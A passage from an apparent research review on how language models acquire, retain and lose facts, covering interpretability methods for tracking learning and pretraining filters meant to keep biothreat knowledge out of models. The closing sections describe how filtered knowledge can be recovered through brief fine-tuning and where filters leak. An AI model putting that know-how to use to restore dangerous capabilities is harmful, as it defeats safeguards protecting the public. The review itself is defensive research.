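Two remedies cut priming by 50 to 95 percent while the model still learned the text. One rewrites the text to introduce the surprising fact in smaller steps. The other discards the largest changes to the weights. Somewhat surprisingly, the model can learn a text without these changes. Perhaps they account for much of the effect on other prompts, as the shared direction did in Palit and colleagues' experiments, but the changes and that direction may be unrelated.

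### Fine-tuning on obscure facts

Fine-tuning can make learned facts harder to recall even when it introduces no new ones. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned Llama-7B separately on two sets of questions about countries, sports and occupations, one covering popular subjects and the other obscure ones. The answers in both sets were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". They then tested the model on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5 percent after training on popular subjects and 37.4 percent after training on obscure ones, compared with 20.1 percent without fine-tuning. The obscure questions therefore still improved accuracy, but less than the popular ones did.

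The proposed explanation is that the model can answer either from the subject's name or from the question words. If it barely knows which sport an obscure player plays, the words "What sport" are a better guide to "soccer" than the name. Training on such examples then shifts attention from the name to the question words for every question of that type. Consistent with this, Llama paid less attention to names after training on obscure subjects.

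In a one-layer transformer, they proved that this can suppress a fact without changing its stored association. They define a fact's salience as the strength of the link between subject and answer in the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on. The model answers wrongly when attention to the name falls below roughly

d / salience

where d is a constant. A fact with twice the salience can therefore survive with half the attention.

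The difference between the two training sets also appeared in ordinary benchmarks. On history questions, Llama scored 61.4 percent after training on the half it had already learned best, 55.6 percent after the other half, and 58.8 percent after both. On two other question sets, a random half worked almost as well as the most popular half, so some well-known facts seem to offset the harm from obscure ones.

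Zucchet and colleagues found no such harm when they fine-tuned on rare people, probably because their network continued to train on biographies, for which it already had suitable attention patterns, while Llama was learning to answer a new kind of question.

Continued pretraining may also change the route a model uses to recall a fact. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* reports that most of the connections in a one-billion-parameter Llama model's recall circuits were replaced after the first pass over updated Wikipedia pages. The analysis compares which connections matter before and after training, so it doesn't show whether restoring the old ones would bring back a lost fact.

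### Whether frequent exposure protects a fact

Ghosal and colleagues proved that a fact's salience after one pass through the data is at least proportional to its exposure count, provided that the subject doesn't appear too often in other contexts. Facts with many exposures should therefore be harder to suppress. Their tests on Llama, which used page views as a proxy for exposure, support this. The choice of training set made little difference for the most popular fifth of test subjects, but the gap grew as the researchers included less popular subjects.

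*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, whose identifiers a model could already recall. The model lost 24 of them during fine-tuning, and a term's popularity in the pretraining corpus did not significantly predict which ones. With only 43 terms, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Terms that appeared in the fine-tuning data were 90 percent less likely to be lost.

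Models also forgot facts about frequent entities when they trained on the updated Wikipedia pages and, as Gottesman and colleagues found, during ordinary pretraining. Frequent exposure may protect a fact when fine-tuning draws attention away from names, but may protect it much less when later text changes the associations themselves. To test this, researchers would need to give invented facts different exposure counts in pretraining, apply the same later training to all of them, and then remove the shared shift to see which facts return.

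## Tracking and predicting factual learning from inside the model

Most explanations of how a model learned its facts come after training. A developer would rather know while training is still running which facts the model is about to learn and which it never will. Several methods look inside the network for learning events that the average loss does not show. Three tests help to judge them:

- **Forecast:** does the method predict, before training ends, which facts the model will know?
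- **Intervention:** does altering the proposed mechanism change when the model learns, or how many exposures it needs?
- **Transfer:** does the account hold for another model or another corpus?

### A precedent from arithmetic

The idea of measuring hidden progress comes largely from research on grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, begins to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers learning modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. They worked out the full algorithm that the trained networks use, which treats numbers as rotations around a circle and adds them by combining the rotations.

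Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it the network had learned at each earlier training step. These progress measures changed smoothly through three phases. The network first memorised the examples, then strengthened the circuit for the general solution, and finally removed the memorised answers.

They could define these measures only after training a network and analyzing how it worked. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that don't require analyzing the particular task, but they are harder to interpret. Facts are also harder to track because the model has to store each birthplace separately, with no general solution to learn. Facts do share a recall circuit, and the closest thing to a progress measure for it is the rise in attention to names during the loss plateau.

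### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss twice, first by token and then by direction in weight space. Their method, POLCA, needs a series of checkpoints and a set of test tokens. It starts by finding the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply. For each token x, it then divides the change in loss between two checkpoints among these directions:

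change in loss on x ≈ Σ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

The sum runs over the directions b, and the full version also corrects for curvature. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along each of two directions, and the slopes for one token are −3 and +3. The loss falls by 0.3 along one direction and rises by 0.3 along the other, so the token's ordinary loss curve stays flat. Finally, the method groups tokens whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction.

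The team tested this on a 9-million-weight transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When the team grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, at most 51 percent of any group involved a carry. POLCA's purest group reached 97 percent. In more than a third of POLCA's groups, the sharpest change came after the average loss had flattened, which happened in none of the ordinary groups. Comparing the purest groups favours POLCA somewhat, because POLCA groups the digits once per direction and so has more chances to produce a pure group. But one of the two leading directions already gave a group with 90 percent carries.

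In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a first clause. We can learn little about facts from this result because the team labelled groups mainly by parts of speech, so a group of birthplaces would probably have looked like a group of proper nouns. A single rare fact also provides too few tokens to form a group. The method is also hard to apply to larger models because it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations.

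### Following features across checkpoints

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint learn different sets of features, so it is hard to tell whether a feature at one checkpoint matches one at another. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for several checkpoints, with separate weights for encoding and reconstructing each checkpoint's activations.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights. To see when a feature mattered, they estimated how much setting it to zero would hurt the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect verb form. They then expressed the effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total:

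relative effect at c = |effect at c| / Σ |effect at every checkpoint|

In Pythia, a feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", barely mattered at 1 billion training tokens (a score of 0.02), mattered most at the middle checkpoint of 4 billion (0.68) and was still in use at 286 billion (0.30). Some earlier features responded only to fragments of words, such as "-ans".

The team chose its checkpoints partly by looking for jumps in accuracy, so an ordinary test had already located the transition before they used the crosscoder to find what changed. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits one set of features to all checkpoints at once, so a feature keeps its identity as it emerges or fades, but it does this only for the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores.

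Neither study tracks facts. A crosscoder with 16,384 features is more likely to reveal a feature that many facts share, such as one for cities, than a feature for any one person's birthplace.

### The shape of the loss landscape

Developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms during training, uses a measure called the local learning coefficient. It describes how many nearby settings of the weights work about as well as the current one. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, roughly,

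V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the acceptable range has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. Researchers estimate λ by taking noisy gradient steps around a checkpoint, which gives one number for each point in training.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses changes in this number to divide training into stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages for a small language model. The model learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Next, heads that attend to the previous token begin to form, followed by induction heads. The main changes in the fifth stage are unknown, so the measure can detect a change without identifying it. According to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local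 Learning Coefficient* (2024), complexity usually increases during a stage.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly matched these changes to known events after training, and that nobody has yet predicted a transition before it happened. A number that describes the whole network is also unlikely to change noticeably when the model learns one rare fact, for much the same reason that the average loss does not.

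### Tracing an answer to its training text

Influence functions start from a finished model and ask which training examples were responsible for an answer. The direct method would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, which is impossible at this scale. The usual approximation is

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training example, z′ is the test sentence, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on each, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The score is high when a step that lowers the loss on z would also lower it on z′. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that the formula applies to smooth quantities such as loss, and that its authors knew of no work showing that it also estimates effects on accuracy.

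In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by retraining. They trained a GPT-2-type model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose subject and object appeared together at least ten times. For the facts the model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that named both the subject and the object. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two, unless that name had 30,000 or more mentions. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

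Accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The first model knew about 660 of the facts. The second no longer knew 261 of those, but it still answered about 400 correctly after their supporting sentences were removed. It also got about 160 facts right that the first had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of distractors. Without "Warsaw", for instance, the model can pick "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. The second model may have answered some of the 400 correctly because the search missed unusual names or because the model guessed well among the listed options.

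For the 261 lost facts, the removed sentences evidently mattered, so a good influence function should rank them highly. With the method that was most consistent overall, only 19 percent of the sentences ranked in the top ten named both subject and object, and 66 percent named just one. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a normalization step that favours very short texts. The rest of the mismatch may arise because the scores are inaccurate, or because separate mentions of a name help the model learn facts about it. The retraining results don't show which explanation is right, because for most names the team removed the sentences naming both subject and object together with those naming just one.

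### Which methods pass which test

The table also covers three methods from earlier sections. The results in it concern factual learning unless it says otherwise.

| Method | Forecast | Intervention | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the loss | No | Untested | Untested |
| Crosscoders | No | Untested for timing | Three model families, for grammar |
| Local learning coefficient | No | Untested | Untested for facts |
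| Influence functions | No | Partly, for grammar | Untested |
| Attention patching | No | Yes | Untested |
| LREs | No | Untested | Partly |
| Gradient statistics | Delays, but not which facts | Yes | Untested in large models |

No method in the table has forecast which individual facts a model will know. The nearest success does not look inside the network at all. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, removed a fixed share of a skill's targets from the training loss while leaving the text itself in place. For example, the model still read "Paris" after "France" but received no training signal for predicting it. They then compared models at the same loss on everything else. If f is the share of targets that remain, the log odds of a correct answer change by

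ln[(f + τ) / (1 + τ)]

where τ, the corpus support, is what the rest of the text teaches about the skill, relative to what the skill's own targets add. They measured τ by training a model with none of the targets.

For a 7-billion-weight model whose training kept 30 percent of the targets stating a country's capital, the formula was off by 0.14 in log odds, even though it was not fitted to any data from that model. That error is less than the 0.31 difference between two runs with different random seeds. In a separate test, results from models with up to a billion weights predicted how much six skills would be delayed at 7 billion weights. These forecasts are of average performance and do not show which capitals the model will know.

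The intervention test has clearer successes. Zucchet and colleagues removed the loss plateau by giving a new model trained attention patterns, and Lu and Zhang raised the number of exposures needed to learn a fact by adding noise to the gradients. For influence functions, Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of grammar in which removing the most influential sentences hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. Marosi and Antal tested a plausible mechanism by removing a chess model's representation of how attacked squares affect the king's moves, but the model needed only 2.9 percent more data to learn how to respond to check. A representation can evidently be involved in a skill without controlling how quickly the model learns it.

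There is less evidence that these methods transfer between models. Crosscoders work on three model families, but each family needs a new set of features. Merullo and colleagues' predictor of training frequency, fitted to LREs in one model, worked on another, but it estimates past exposure rather than future recall. The broadest result again comes from model outputs alone. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes models whose predictions first follow word frequency and later depend more on longer word sequences.

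Alternatively, researchers can test the model on a list of known facts at every checkpoint and record the log probability of each correct answer. This takes little compute. Ten thousand questions of 20 tokens each come to 200,000 tokens, about a twentieth of the tokens in one training step of Chang and colleagues' main experiment. The method shows directly which facts on the list the model has learned and works for any model, so for most purposes it is the better tool at present.

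A model's current score is a poor predictor of learning before scores begin to move. Marosi and Antal took models that scored near the floor on a withheld skill and compared how much data each needed to acquire it. The current score ordered 53 percent of model pairs correctly, barely better than chance. A measure based on how well a normally trained model of the same size performs at the same general loss ordered 85 percent correctly, but it requires a second training run. A mechanistic method would be worth using if it could do as well from the first model alone.

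### Filtering hazardous knowledge

Developers who want to keep a model from learning dangerous information need to know how many exposures it can have without learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The first stage of their filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data. The other version passed flagged documents to a classifier, which returned many of them to the training data.

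The team tested the models on biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. In one format the prompt listed all four options, and in the other the model scored each answer separately. Guessing gives 25 percent accuracy in both.

| Filter in main training / final stage | Four options shown | Answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
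| List only / list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List only / list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier / list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier / list only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering removed most of the measurable knowledge with almost no loss of general ability. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing material. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection if a model can search for the relevant papers.

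In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, reached a loss on medical text that unfiltered training would have reached with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

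This is compatible with the finding that larger models learn rarer facts. Rathi and Radford compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the gap between them can widen as models grow even if the larger filtered model knows more than the smaller one. Rathi and Radford worry that a sufficiently large model could learn dangerous capabilities from the few examples that a filter misses.

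The resistance to fine-tuning also has limits. Marosi and Antal calculate that the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack amounted to 0.055 percent of pretraining. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only 3 percent of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language, and then added the rest back. The model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1 percent of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. An attacker with enough data could recover a filtered subject with far less training than a new model would need.

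### How much may slip through

In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the word list flagged about 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch. If that rate applied evenly, a fact stated 500 times in the original data would still appear ten times after filtering, and one stated 5,000 times would appear 100 times. In Lu and Zhang's small models, ten and 100 exposures correspond to about 20 and 80 percent recall. The same filter could therefore work for an obscure fact but not for a well-known one.

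If the threshold is a frequency, the answer also depends on model size. Gu and colleagues found that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. A filter that misses 2 percent of documents would have to miss only about 0.14 percent to give the same protection in the larger model. This is a long extrapolation from their experiments, but it suggests that developers should retest a filter before using it for a larger model.

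If spacing matters, so does the timing of the leaks, because an exposure near the end of training has less time to fade. That is a reason to filter the final stage most strictly, but the table does not clearly support doing so. In both pairs of models that differ only in the final stage, the stricter filter lowered the score when the model judged answers separately and raised it when the model saw all the options.

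Catch rates can also differ greatly between facts, which an average doesn't show. The test documents were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The filter could miss almost every mention of a fact that circulates mainly in forum posts with none of the listed terms. Filtering also became much less effective when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their labels, even when this raised a low error rate only slightly. They also note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short snippets in English documents.

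All of these calculations assume that a model learns a fact only from text that states it. Marosi and Antal's formula also counts related text. It gives the effective share of the training signal as (f + τ)/(1 + τ), where f is the fraction of direct evidence that remains and τ represents the contribution of related text. In their chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 later. With those values, a filter that left 2 percent of the direct evidence would leave an effective share of about 15 percent early in training and 3.4 percent later. Even a filter that removed all direct evidence would leave some signal. The chess values may not apply to biology, and without fitted parameters the formula worked poorly for several other skills.

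Their results on capitals suggest that related text can matter for facts too. When they returned the missing targets at the end of training, the model needed 12 times as much data to learn a scrambled list of capitals as to learn the real one. This may be partly because they removed a capital only where it followed the country's name, so a phrase such as "Paris, the capital of France" still gave the model a direct training signal.

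The filtered biology models scored about 10 points above chance when given all the options, but close to chance when they evaluated each answer separately. To score above chance, they may have learned from documents that the filter missed, inferred some answers from ordinary biology, or used hints in the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which makes the last explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

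Related text probably undermines a filter more for some targets than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced unsafe pictures after training on collections in which a filter found none.

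A developer could estimate the threshold for a particular model and training run by planting invented facts in the training data, as Lu and Zhang recommend. But no other text implies an invented fact, so the threshold would be too lenient for any dangerous fact that a model can partly work out from ordinary biology.
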